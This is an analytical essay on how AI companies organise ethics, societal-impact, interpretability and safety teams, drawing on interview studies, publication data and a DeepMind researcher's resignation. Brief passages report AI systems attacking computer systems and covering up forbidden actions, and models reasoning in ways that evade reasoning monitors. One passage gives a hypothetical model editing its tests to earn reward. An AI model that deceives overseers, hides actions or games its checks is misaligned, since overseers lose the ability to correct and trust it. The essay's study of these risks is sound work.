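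The first hires included Matt Botvinick, a former senior director of research at Google DeepMind, who was to lead work on AI and the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's social and economic effects at OpenAI, joined to connect Anthropic's economic research to the training of its models. Anthropic also hired the economist Anton Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia. Saffron Huang, who led the study of Claude's values, had already come to Societal Impacts from DeepMind and the UK AI Safety Institute, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Saffron Huang*.

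Anthropic promised that the Institute would use its inside access for "reporting candidly about what we're learning". On the same day, it expanded its Public Policy team, which argues for the company's positions on issues like export controls, and gave that team a separate head, Sarah Heck. Separating the teams makes sense because people who defend a company's policies have a reason to avoid findings that undermine those policies.

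The Institute's research agenda, which Anthropic (2026) published on 7 May, has 35 topics in four areas.

| Area | Topics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Economic diffusion | 12 | How will people become experts if AI does the work of junior staff? |
| Threats and resilience | 6 | Does AI help attackers more than defenders? |
| AI systems in the wild | 11 | Does relying on AI weaken people's critical thinking? |
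| AI-driven research | 6 | How could people slow down AI that was rapidly improving itself? |

Anthropic wrote that the Institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes", for instance by changing how the company releases a technology, but the agenda does not give the Institute any power to delay a release. Anthropic developed the agenda with the trust that oversees the company's public mission, and expects the trust to use the Institute's findings. That would give the researchers an influential audience outside the product groups.

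### The interpretability team changes its priorities

The Institute does not include Anthropic's alignment or interpretability teams, and Anthropic's announcement did not explain why. Anthropic's *Alignment* says that the alignment researchers develop methods for training Claude and design its character. They may therefore need to be closer to model development than people who measure Claude's effects. The boundary is not rigid, since Alex Tamkin, one of the Clio paper's two lead authors, moved from Societal Impacts to the alignment team in 2025.

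The interpretability team has since changed its research focus, with no announced change in its reporting line. For years its main aim was to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that over the previous year the team had turned to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also continuing some basic science.

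The team wants to directly inspect what happens inside a model, partly because reading its written reasoning may become a less reliable way to catch bad behaviour. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which Anthropic published in May, describes one way to inspect a model's internal activity, by training Claude to turn it into readable text.

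Another of Lindsey's reasons was that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Somebody had to find out why, and interpretability researchers are well placed to investigate what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

The team gave up much of its founding question to meet the company's immediate needs, which somewhat resembles absorption, but those needs were about safety and Lindsey presented the new priorities as the team's own. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar turn by Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers a year earlier. Two teams at rival companies are more likely to have responded to the same scientific difficulties and faster progress in AI than to the same pressure from managers, though that pressure may have played some part.

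### Does Anthropic publish bad news about itself?

Ganguli says his job is to find "inconvenient truths" and tell the public about them. The best example so far is the Clio paper's account of what the safety classifiers missed. The account was embarrassing and could have helped people evade the classifiers. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field he was "pretty surprised" that the team could be so open about it.

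Anthropic's economists have also published pessimistic results. In *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, the fastest-growing economies are much richer but offer knowledge workers worse wages and job prospects. Peter McCrory, the company's chief economist, said in September 2026 that he expected AI to widen inequality between workers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026).

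These forecasts are weaker evidence of independence than the Clio paper. A prediction that AI will replace expensive professionals may worry the public, but it may also attract their employers. A harder test of independence would be publishing a study that showed a popular Claude feature harmed its users. The team could produce one, because it told Field it would next focus on emotional reliance on chatbots.

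Anthropic also has some choice in how it uses the findings. It asked nearly 81,000 Claude users what they wanted from AI and what they feared. Co-founder Daniela Amodei's foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) used the survey for stories about a lawyer who began reading *Hamlet* and a worker who had time to cook with their mother. It was reasonable for her to choose happy examples, but the survey itself is a better source on users' fears. Anthropic has run a pilot that gave outside researchers aggregate data on how people use Claude. A permanent version would let outsiders check some of the team's conclusions, though Anthropic would still decide what data they got.

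### How much does the research change?

Most of the documented changes are to Anthropic's safety systems. After the Clio study, the company improved its detection of coordinated abuse and made Clio part of its routine monitoring. One earlier project led to changes in the rules for Claude's behaviour. In 2023, the team and Huang's non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 randomly chosen Americans to agree on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic compared their rules with its own and made some changes.

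Anthropic confidently describes the team's influence on its products, but the members were more cautious when they spoke to Field. Most wanted the company to use their research more in Claude's consumer chatbot and coding tool, and most said they were short of time and resources. Because they were otherwise very positive about Anthropic, and its press officers were present, these complaints deserve more weight than their praise.

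McCrory's team hopes to influence commercial decisions too. It is studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though McCrory said, "I don't actually know if it's possible or not." He wants the company to understand the trade-offs between public benefit and profit.

No former member of Societal Impacts is known to have said publicly that managers suppressed a study, and Ganguli told Field that in four years he had never felt unsupported. Both are some evidence that Anthropic supports the team, given how many people left OpenAI with complaints about resources or publication. But Ganguli is a manager at Anthropic, and the team needs the company's approval to publish.

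Others have been more sceptical of the company. Field doubted that the team's freedom would last as Anthropic's commercial interests grew, and her colleagues at The Verge gave a podcast about her article the title *Anthropic's quest to study the negative effects of AI is under pressure*. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Coxon was criticising that race and not the Institute, but if he is right, studying Claude's effects on society is far from enough, however honest the studies are.

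### Less work on bias?

Bias was one of the team's first subjects. Durmus's first paper there examined whether the opinions offered by models like Claude fairly represent people around the world. The team also studied how to reduce discrimination. None of the 35 topics in the Institute's 2026 agenda is about bias or discrimination by AI models.

Anthropic has expanded its economic and security work. In June 2026 it pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). The red team now offers a service that looks for security flaws in open-source software, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. On 1 December, Anthropic's *Research* listed 39 posts by the red team, 30 by Societal Impacts and 28 by the economists.

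Bias research has therefore almost certainly become a smaller part of the group's stated priorities. It is much less clear whether Anthropic does less of it in total, because the post counts are not divided by subject, no staffing figures for bias work are public, and other teams may test Claude for bias before release. The group's agenda still includes other ethical issues, such as surveillance, unequal access to AI and how much say workers have over changes to their jobs.

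Politics may have affected which kinds of bias get attention. In 2025 President Trump banned the federal government from buying "woke AI". Months later, Field noted, Anthropic published an account of how it tries to make Claude more politically even-handed. This work addresses bias towards one party's opinions, but a politically even-handed model could still give worse answers to some groups of users.

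## What do the people who do this work say about being reorganised?

Many of the employees who have spoken publicly about their teams at Google, OpenAI and other companies had resigned or lost their jobs. Researchers have also interviewed people who do similar work but have never been in the news, and usually don't name them or their employers. The interviewees' most common complaint is that their work comes second to product launches. Ali and colleagues are unusual in also treating frequent reorganisation as a main obstacle.

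### Three bosses in three months

Several of the 25 people in Ali and colleagues' study said that "reorgs" kept changing their own teams or the product teams they advised. The only detailed example comes from a doctoral student the researchers call James, whose team had three bosses during his three-month internship at a large technology company. He could not find out what the team had already tried, so he risked repeating old projects.

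James thought managers treated the company's structure like a website. He said the culture led people to believe they could run "constant A/B tests on your personnel". In an A/B test, engineers show two versions of a page to different users and keep the one that does better. A reorganisation is harder to evaluate, because it usually changes everyone's job at once and so leaves no control group. Its effect on fairness work may not show for a year, while a website test may produce a result within days.

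Ali and colleagues add that reorganisations can break the relationships ethics staff depend on. They don't quote anyone who lost a contact that way, but their other interviews support the inference well. Before presenting his results, Dave, who worked in trust and safety, asked around to find out whose opinion mattered in a product team. Ayesha, who had worked at several companies, needed engineers' help but had to avoid messaging them too often. Kate learned each team's jargon, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", and offered to help people make a better product. Most of what these three learned was about particular colleagues, and it is much less useful once those colleagues move.

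A specialist who loses a friendly product manager may also struggle to find another. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at big technology companies, and six replied. Only one had heard of a responsible-AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are far too few to estimate how many product managers know of such teams.

In late 2019, Bogdana Rakova and three co-authors interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. One co-author, Rumman Chowdhury, later led Twitter's ethics team. Fourteen of the interviewees worked on responsible AI without a team, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Their ability to settle a dispute also often depended on personal contacts they trusted.

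Volunteers are probably the most vulnerable in a reorganisation. A new manager has no duty to let them continue, and if they stop, they leave no vacancy for anyone to notice.

### Launch dates and targets

The other two obstacles in Ali and colleagues' study are launch dates and targets. Executives set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. Product teams often consult ethics staff only after training a model, when fixing a serious problem could mean missing the date. The two groups then argue about the delay as much as the harm. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend "our team getting in the way of somebody's product launch".

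*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published up to August 2025. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development.

Targets cause trouble because companies judge teams by a few headline numbers, such as revenue or monthly users. James's job was to assess whether his company should slow its platform down to make it more responsible. To persuade anyone, he had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by acting, and he never saw evidence strong enough to show that.

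Staff have tried to change the targets. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) draws on interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Nearly every meeting of such people that the researchers attended included a discussion of how to get ethics into annual staff reviews. Rakova and her co-authors heard from volunteers who could not work out how to describe their responsible-AI work in those reviews. A reorganisation probably makes this worse, because a new manager has little except the numbers to go on.

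Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees were also unsure where ethics staff belonged. Some companies had to choose between placing them under an inward-looking executive, such as the chief technical officer, and an outward-looking one, such as the chief lawyer. Ethics staff tended to get whatever work the legal, policy, safety and research departments were not already doing. A job defined this way is easy to lose when the company reorganises those departments.

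*Owning Ethics* also warns that the industry could absorb ethics into its own beliefs that the ablest people rise to the top, that technology can solve social problems and that the market rewards the best solutions. Even without a reorganisation, a team that kept its budget and its leader could come to treat ethics as a checklist that engineers complete before launch. Metcalf and colleagues even list reorganisations that create or promote an ethics initiative among the ways companies show off how seriously they take ethics.

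### Who takes the risk?

Ali and colleagues argue that all three obstacles shift risk from the company to individual employees. If no procedure requires anyone to look for harm, an employee who finds some must decide whether to hold up her colleagues' launch. She could lose their goodwill and perhaps a promotion if she speaks up, or be blamed for having known if she says nothing and the harm occurs.

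Dave, who had started the AI ethics work at his company, left because he expected to have to blow the whistle and, he said, "there were really no protections in place for me". Interviewees thought speaking up was more dangerous for people from marginalised groups, who often felt a stronger duty to do it. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru's departure from Google as a warning.

Ordinary software engineers face similar risks. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 of them between May and August 2022 and interviewed 21. One engineer's client wanted to round down the map coordinates of properties, which would have wrongly denied some people insurance. The engineer suggested that the software answer "maybe" for properties near a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client refused, and the engineer's manager threatened to fire him if he didn't do the work.

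People found it easier to object if they had savings or seniority, and harder if they had dependants or were on a work visa. One interviewee pointed out that an Indian engineer on an American H-1B visa who loses their job must find another quickly or leave the country.

The size of the concern mattered too. When an engineer reported a possible error in a simulation of lifting cranes, his company investigated at once. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in objecting to the business model, because he would in effect be asking the founders to close the company.

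Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had ethical concerns, so their study can't measure how common such concerns are. A 2024 survey of 421 developers provides some evidence that they are widespread. Over half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026).

Ali and colleagues' interviewees relied on allies in middle management, so a reorganisation that removed a sympathetic manager could add to their personal risk. But some of Widder and colleagues' respondents found it harder to object to a friendly boss, and one said working remotely helped because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

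### A fairness specialist loses her partner

The studies' findings suggest how a reorganisation might go for one person, though none of the studies follows someone through one. Suppose a fairness specialist has spent a year advising the team behind a speech-to-text service. The service gets 8% of words wrong on average, but 13% for speakers with one accent. She and the product manager have agreed on a limit of 10% for every accent, and he has promised her money to label new recordings. The next launch is 14 weeks away, and she needs ten weeks: four for labelling, two for testing and four for the engineers' fixes.

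The company then moves the service to another division. The product manager gets a different product, and his successor's main target is the number of minutes of speech that customers transcribe. The specialist keeps her job, her software and her old results. She has to rebuild almost everything else:

- **Contacts.** She must find out who now makes decisions and which engineer understands the training data.
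- **Money.** The promise to pay for labelling was a spoken one, and the new manager has other plans for the budget.
- **The limit.** The new manager asks why it is 10% and not 12%. No law answers that, so they negotiate again.
- **The argument.** The old manager worried about complaints. To persuade the new one, she needs evidence that people with this accent use the service less, and she has never collected any.

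If rebuilding her contacts takes three weeks and the rest takes another three, she will need 16 weeks and finish two weeks after the launch, even though nobody refused her anything. If the company reorganises twice a year, she will spend 12 weeks a year, nearly a quarter of her time, recovering from reorganisations.

The times are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether an agreement is personal or official. If the company had a written limit and a compulsory test, the new manager would have inherited both. A few of Ali and colleagues' interviewees described a similar system, which they usually liked. Every project began with an impact assessment, and a committee had to approve the sensitive ones.

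These procedures have become more common. Deng and colleagues found that studies published since 2023 describe more dedicated jobs and more routine fairness tests, and that keeping good records now counts towards some employees' performance targets. A change of partner may therefore do less damage than it did when Ali and colleagues did their interviews. But staff numbers remain low, and Deng and colleagues describe many of the design and policy jobs as insecure.

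Ethics staff might also welcome a reorganisation if it gives them a more receptive product team to work with. Some told Ali and colleagues that they had given up on product teams that were indifferent to their advice or annoyed by it.

### Where are the alignment researchers?

Few of the people in these studies worked on AI safety, and almost none were alignment researchers. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) came closer in *Organization Matters*, interviewing 17 people in China who attacked generative AI models to find harmful outputs or worked closely with those who did. They found that organisational resistance and inertia weakened this testing. But more than half of the participants had under a year's experience of it, and only six worked on AI risks inside technology companies. The paper mentions reorganisations when summarising Ali and colleagues' research, so it does not independently confirm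 their finding.

*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes interviews with researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models. All of them reported regular internal discussions about AI that improves itself. One was impressed that leaders "are aware of these worries and talk openly about them". That is encouraging, but the interviews were about automating research, and an executive can discuss a danger openly without giving anyone the staff or authority to deal with it. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed also found their coworkers agreeable.

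Deng and colleagues call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where they think the pace and the stakes may create different problems. Because alignment researchers rely heavily on unreleased models and computing power, a new boss could stop their work faster. OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of chips, which is consistent with this, but it was one unusual team.

### Which findings can bear weight?

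| Study | Participants | Date | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | 17 people working on ethics at large technology companies | Published 2019 | Pressure for profit, faith in technical fixes, unclear place in the company |
| *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* | 26 people at 19 organisations | Late 2019 | Unclear roles, unsuitable targets, reliance on personal contacts |
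| Widder and colleagues | 115 software engineers, 21 of whom gave interviews | 2022 | Money, visas, workplace culture, company incentives |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 people, mostly ethics staff | Published 2023 | Launch dates, targets, reorganisations |
| Ren and colleagues | 17 people involved in testing generative AI in China | Published 2025 | Organisational resistance and inertia |

The evidence that business goals crowd out ethics work is strong, because different people have told researchers so in different years. Unsuitable targets, reliance on personal contacts and fear for one's career each appear in at least two of these studies. Only Ali and colleagues identify reorganisation as a main obstacle. Deng and colleagues sort the obstacles in their 161 studies under four headings, none of which is reorganisation.

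Rakova and her co-authors asked how responsible-AI work had changed over time, so their interviewees had a chance to complain about reorganisations. These interviewees may have suffered less from reorganisations. On average they had been with their employers for more than five years, long enough to know whom to ask after a change of boss, whereas James had been with his for only three months.

Reorganisation probably weakens ethics work. If staff get things done through personal contacts, and reorganisations separate them from those contacts, some harm is almost certain. The interviews can't show how much, or whether ethics staff suffer more than others. Some of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said reorganisations were stressful for product teams too.

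Participants also often recommended people they knew for interviews, and these people may have shared their opinions and grievances. Because the companies are anonymous, nobody can match an interview to a particular merger or closure. Some of the researchers also worked for companies with a stake in the subject. Ali and colleagues included one researcher from Google Research, and five of the 2026 review's nine authors were at Microsoft Research.

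A better study would interview the same people before and after a reorganisation. Deng and colleagues describe a similar study, in which a researcher named Vaast interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023. The practitioners felt that the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously between the two interviews.

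## Do ethics and safety researchers in the same company work together?

Some do, but nobody has measured how many. The interview studies covered too few safety researchers to tell. Published papers show who has worked together, and two large projects at Google DeepMind combined ethics and safety. In 2026 a DeepMind safety researcher also campaigned against a military contract, an issue people more often associate with ethics staff.

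### A map of co-authors

A co-authorship network links any two researchers who have written a paper together. Suppose Ana and Ben write two papers about biased hiring software, Ben and Carla write one about bias and reliability, and Carla and Dev write one about deceptive models. Ana and Dev have never worked together, but three links connect them. Analysts often treat frequent co-authors as closer, for instance by setting the length of each link to one divided by the pair's number of joint papers. The link from Ana to Ben is then 0.5 long, and the whole path from Ana to Dev is 2.5.

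For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller built such a network from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove papers whose main subject was neither. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. They kept only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, because including the rest would have made the network too sparse to analyse.

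In this network, 83.1% of the links joined two people from the same field. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about 50%, so the fields do seem divided, but the figure probably exaggerates the divide. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers, and 51% of the people in the network had used terms from both fields. Their percentages for the whole network and for each field are consistent only if they counted just two groups, so they apparently left the mixed authors out or assigned each one to the nearer field. Co-authors also tend to get the same label because every paper they share counts towards both of their classifications.

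The divide looks smaller when measured by distance. Of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs and 15.0% of ethics pairs. An ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher, which suggests that AI ethics is a loose collection of small groups.

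The evidence that a few people connect the two fields is also weaker than it first appears. The best-connected 1% of authors were on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the fields, but when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random, the same 1% were still on 52.9%. In most networks, prolific authors connect everyone else, whatever their field.

The study doesn't break these figures down by employer, so it can't show whether a shared employer brings the fields together. Testing that would require recording where each author worked at the time of each paper, then comparing the links within companies to the links between companies.

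Even that would miss a lot of corporate work, because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and company reports, which is how AI companies release much of their research. At Anthropic, the Societal Impacts team's election tests helped the safety staff decide what to work on, and that kind of cooperation may not lead to a joint paper. A long list of authors can also overstate cooperation, since two people can each write a section of the same report and hardly speak.

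### What companies choose to publish

*The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (Ahmed et al., 2024) found that only 34.5% of 519 companies that do AI research had published papers on AI's ethical, social and legal dimensions. Google, Microsoft and IBM published as much of this research as elite universities. The data end in 2022, before most of the team closures and mergers at the largest companies.

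*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covered a later period and fewer organisations. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies and six American universities, and identified 1,178 on safety or reliability. They divided credit for each paper by authorship, so OpenAI got half a paper if two of the four authors worked there.

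By this count, companies devoted 16% of their research to safety and reliability, compared with 12% at universities. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics did most of the research on bias.

Strauss and colleagues go too far when they write that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers". Their chart gives no figure where an organisation had fewer than ten papers in a category, so a company with nine papers on bias would look the same as one with none. They also put each paper in only one of eight categories. If an ethics specialist and an alignment researcher tested together whether a training method treats dialects fairly, their paper would count as ethics, alignment or testing, and the chart would not show that they had worked together.

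Strauss and colleagues think companies used to understand bias as a measurable difference in how a system treats groups of people, but increasingly see it as part of a model's personality, to be fixed before release. If so, alignment researchers have taken over a question from ethics researchers and changed it, and ethics work would have been absorbed without any reorganisation. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk, but a count of papers can't show anyone's motives.

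Both companies and universities neglected harms to the public. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and addictive design, and found them in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Misinformation had one of the widest gaps, with 53 university papers and eight from companies.

Publication counts are also getting worse as a measure of what companies do. DeepMind published far less in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind may be withholding research from competitors, and that it has changed from a pure research laboratory into the developer of the Gemini models. Its ethics and safety staff could have begun to work together more closely then while writing fewer papers. Outsiders also do most of the research on how companies handle these subjects internally. Only about a fifth of the 161 studies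 that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an author in industry.

### Sharing a subject without sharing the work

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also sorted the few papers that did more than ignore the other field. Besides the 59 that combined the two fields, 32 were hostile, with authors mostly attacking the other field's priorities. In the largest group, 72 papers, authors put both fields' concerns side by side without working out how they affect each other, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence. Safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to fall into this group, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be hostile.

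The same thing could happen in a company. A fairness team and an alignment team could present at the same meeting and still miss problems that involve both subjects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making a language model less toxic can bias its predictions against marginalised groups. A safety team could correctly report fewer toxic answers even though the model had become worse for some of the people the ethics team was supposed to protect. Colleagues are better placed than outsiders to catch this because they can test both effects on the same model before its release.

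The 59 papers that combined the fields were often about whose values an AI system should follow. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of the papers that ignored the other field. None dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with 20% of the other group. This may partly reflect the small sample. But it makes sense that a philosopher and an alignment researcher would work together on questions about values. They are less likely to work together on a defence against hackers, even though someone still has to decide which users it may wrongly block.

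Kasirzadeh, who studies the divide between ethics and safety researchers, is affiliated with both DeepMind and a university.

### Two projects at DeepMind

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues proposed testing AI at three levels: what a system can produce (its capability), what happens when people use it, and how it affects institutions and society. For a model that can write false news stories, a tester might first check how plausible the stories are, then whether readers believe them, and then whether people who see many of them stop trusting real news. Most safety tests at the time covered only capability.

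All 13 authors worked at DeepMind. Laura Weidinger had already led a paper on the ethical and social risks of language models, and the framework's two upper levels reflect that kind of work. The safety ideas came from system safety, a branch of engineering that covers how accidents arise from the way people and machines interact. They included the framework's central idea, that context determines whether a capability causes harm. Engineers used system safety long before anyone worried about deceptive language models, so Weidinger and her colleagues could borrow from it without help from DeepMind's alignment researchers. The framework is good evidence that ethics researchers at DeepMind used ideas about safety, but weaker evidence that they worked with the alignment researchers.

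*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) is a better example. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who had also worked on the framework, led this book-length report on AI systems that plan and act for their users. It covers value alignment, accidents and misuse, as well as manipulation, privacy, unequal access and the environment. Zachary Kenton and Victoria Krakovna, both DeepMind alignment researchers, were among its co-authors. An assistant that books a holiday or answers someone's email raises both safety and ethics questions, because it has to do what its user wants without exploiting the user or harming other people.

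However, even when a report has separate chapters on safety and equity, the two groups may not have worked together. Specialists can write their own chapters and leave an editor to combine them. A recommendation that neither group would have reached alone would be stronger evidence of cooperation, such as a limit on how far an assistant may put its user's interests ahead of a stranger's.

The framework came out in October 2023 and the assistants report in April 2024, the same month Google announced the transfer of its responsible-AI teams to DeepMind. The researchers must have done the work before the transfer, so the transfer can't have caused them to cooperate.

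Neither project would change a model unless the people who test models adopted its ideas. Weidinger evidently kept working on testing, since she was later the first author of a 2024 paper on safety and responsibility evaluations of advanced AI models. But Strauss and colleagues found that companies' reports of misuse focused on people with bad intentions and contained little about harms from ordinary commercial use. They add that companies acknowledged the risk of manipulative persuasion in their system cards without describing safeguards to match. These criticisms concern harms at the second and third levels of Weidinger's framework.

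The consequences of a bad result matter more than how many pages of a model report deal with bias or catastrophic risk. Under its 2025 rules, for example, OpenAI can hold back a model over biological weapons, but the rules have no threshold for unfair treatment. A company could devote 20 pages to bias and two to biological weapons, and still only the biological weapons findings might be able to delay the launch.

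### A safety researcher campaigns against a weapons contract

In July 2026, Alex Turner, the safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind over Google's Pentagon contract, published *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, a long account of his campaign. It gives only his side, but it includes dates, numbers and admissions of failure.

Turner began with a different cause. In January 2026, after US Department of Homeland Security officers had killed at least two people, he wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the agencies involved. In February, the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance, and Turner feared Google would accept the terms Anthropic was refusing.

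Turner posted a message in a DeepMind discussion channel urging the industry to support Anthropic, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He wrote to them privately about a petition to Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist. About 250 people at DeepMind and Google Research signed it within a day or two. In March, Dean and 18 DeepMind employees signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, eight of the employees through Turner.

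Turner also took holiday to write a 25-page proposal for contracts like this one. It would have created a review body, chosen by the chief scientist, to advise on government deals. Google's cloud division would have had two of the seven seats, and the body could have delayed a contract by ten days at most. If executives overruled the body, Google's AI staff would have learned of it in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. According to Turner, they never did. People who worked for them seemed keen on it but said an answer would take months.

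Google signed the contract in April. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, describes it as having no restrictions on autonomous weapons or surveillance. Turner writes, more precisely, that the contract included non-binding wording about what "should not" happen. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), he added that Google could not veto how the military used its models and had agreed to modify their safety filters. Fortune also reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

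Hassabis argued that Google had to work with governments so that democratic values would win, and that its AI principles had not changed. He also said that governance boards "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". His doubts about boards are reasonable, since executives can ignore or replace them. His claim about the principles is much harder to accept, because Google had already deleted its written promises on weapons and surveillance. Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract and credits an ethics review for that decision, so some reviewers there apparently had real influence.

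Surveillance is a standard subject of AI ethics, but Turner also connected the contract to his own field. The military would run Gemini in isolated data centres, where Google's staff could not check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception and perhaps nobody else would have the training to do so. A model inclined to deceive people would therefore face less supervision where it could do more damage. This is a plausible argument for treating the contract as both an ethics and a safety problem. But Turner put it in an appendix, in reply to a question he expected about existential risk, and his account of his motives begins with the killings in January.

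He had plenty of support, but it is hard to call this cooperation between ethics and safety teams. His account describes dealings with executives, policy staff, lawyers and sympathetic colleagues, but no joint work with DeepMind's ethics or responsibility researchers. Some of them may have signed the petition, and he kept many people's names private, but signing a petition involves very little shared work. The campaign is evidence that a safety researcher can care about an ethics question, but weaker evidence that the company had given the two groups a way to pursue it together.

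### Same employer or same opinions?

Working for the same company made Turner's campaign easier, because he and his colleagues shared a discussion channel and were all objecting to something their employer was about to do. But he recruited for the petition partly from people who had already reacted with a heart. The channel helped him find people who agreed with him, which is different from persuading ethics and safety staff to share each other's concerns.

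Opposition to military work at DeepMind also began before his campaign. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reported that 200 employees, about 5% of the laboratory's staff, had signed a letter against military contracts in May 2024. Researchers from OpenAI and Google acted together without sharing an employer when they signed the legal brief, although a court case brought them together.

The two DeepMind projects have a similar problem. Gabriel, Weidinger and several of their colleagues worked on both. People who enjoy working across fields look for partners who do too, and a laboratory may hire them for that reason. A large number of joint papers could then reflect whom the company recruited and have little to do with how it arranged its teams.

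A reorganisation offers a fairer test, because most of the people involved do not choose it. A researcher could take everyone whom Google moved to DeepMind in April 2024 and check how often they wrote with safety researchers before and after. Suppose the share of their papers with a safety co-author rose from 2% to 8%, while the share among similar ethics researchers at companies that had not reorganised rose from 2% to 6% because the spread of language models gave the two fields more topics in common. The move could then account for about two percentage points of the six-point rise. The comparison would have to include people who later left Google, since those who disliked working with the other field might leave first. It would also have to use shares of papers instead of totals, because DeepMind now publishes less.

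## Is a separate team safer than one spread through research and product groups?

Joint papers are poor evidence of whether a company's models are safe. On safety, executives have mostly argued for embedded staff and critics for a separate team, and they often don't address each other's arguments because executives value access and critics value independence. Embedded staff see a model early and can use the same machines as the people who train it. A separate team can be set up so that nobody with a launch date to meet controls its budget or its members' careers.

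### The case for embedded staff

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for integrating safety work with model development in their May 2024 reply to Jan Leike, which called for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Sundar Pichai had given a similar reason a month earlier for moving Google's responsible-AI researchers to DeepMind. On this view, engineers have to make a model safe while they are building it, because a reviewer who sees only the finished model can do little except accept or reject it.

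Suppose a training run lasts 12 weeks, and in the third week the model learns to earn its reward by editing the tests that check its work. An embedded researcher who notices in week four can get the reward corrected and restart from the last good copy, which sets the run back a week or two. A central team that receives the finished model finds the same habit in week 13. The company can then either add a filter, which leaves the habit in place, or repeat ten weeks of training, which few managers would agree to. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri used the same reasoning in October 2026 when he said the company was improving its monitoring to catch worrying behaviour "earlier in the training process", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

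Embedded researchers can also use their group's computing power. OpenAI's separate Superalignment team received only a small part of the computing power it expected, Tech Brew reported. But research managers had refused the team's requests, so placing the team in their groups would have helped only if they had come to value its work more.

The last advantage of spreading safety staff through other teams is social. Engineers will probably listen to a colleague who helped them fix a bug last week, whereas they can easily ignore someone from another division who brings a list of objections just before a launch. The colleague will also know which of her objections are worth arguing over.

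### The case for a central team

In an annual review, a manager can point to a launch but rarely to an accident that was prevented. If the same manager also reviews the safety staff, the staff will learn which findings are welcome. Even if nobody suppresses a finding, a tester who has lost two arguments about borderline results may describe the next one more gently, and the executives who read her summary won't know about the earlier arguments.

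Embedding safety staff in research and product groups can also leave nobody seeing all the risks together. This was Constantin's main criticism of OpenAI's decision to divide Preparedness work by subject. A shared boss only partly solves this, because she will mostly see what each group thought was important enough to send her.

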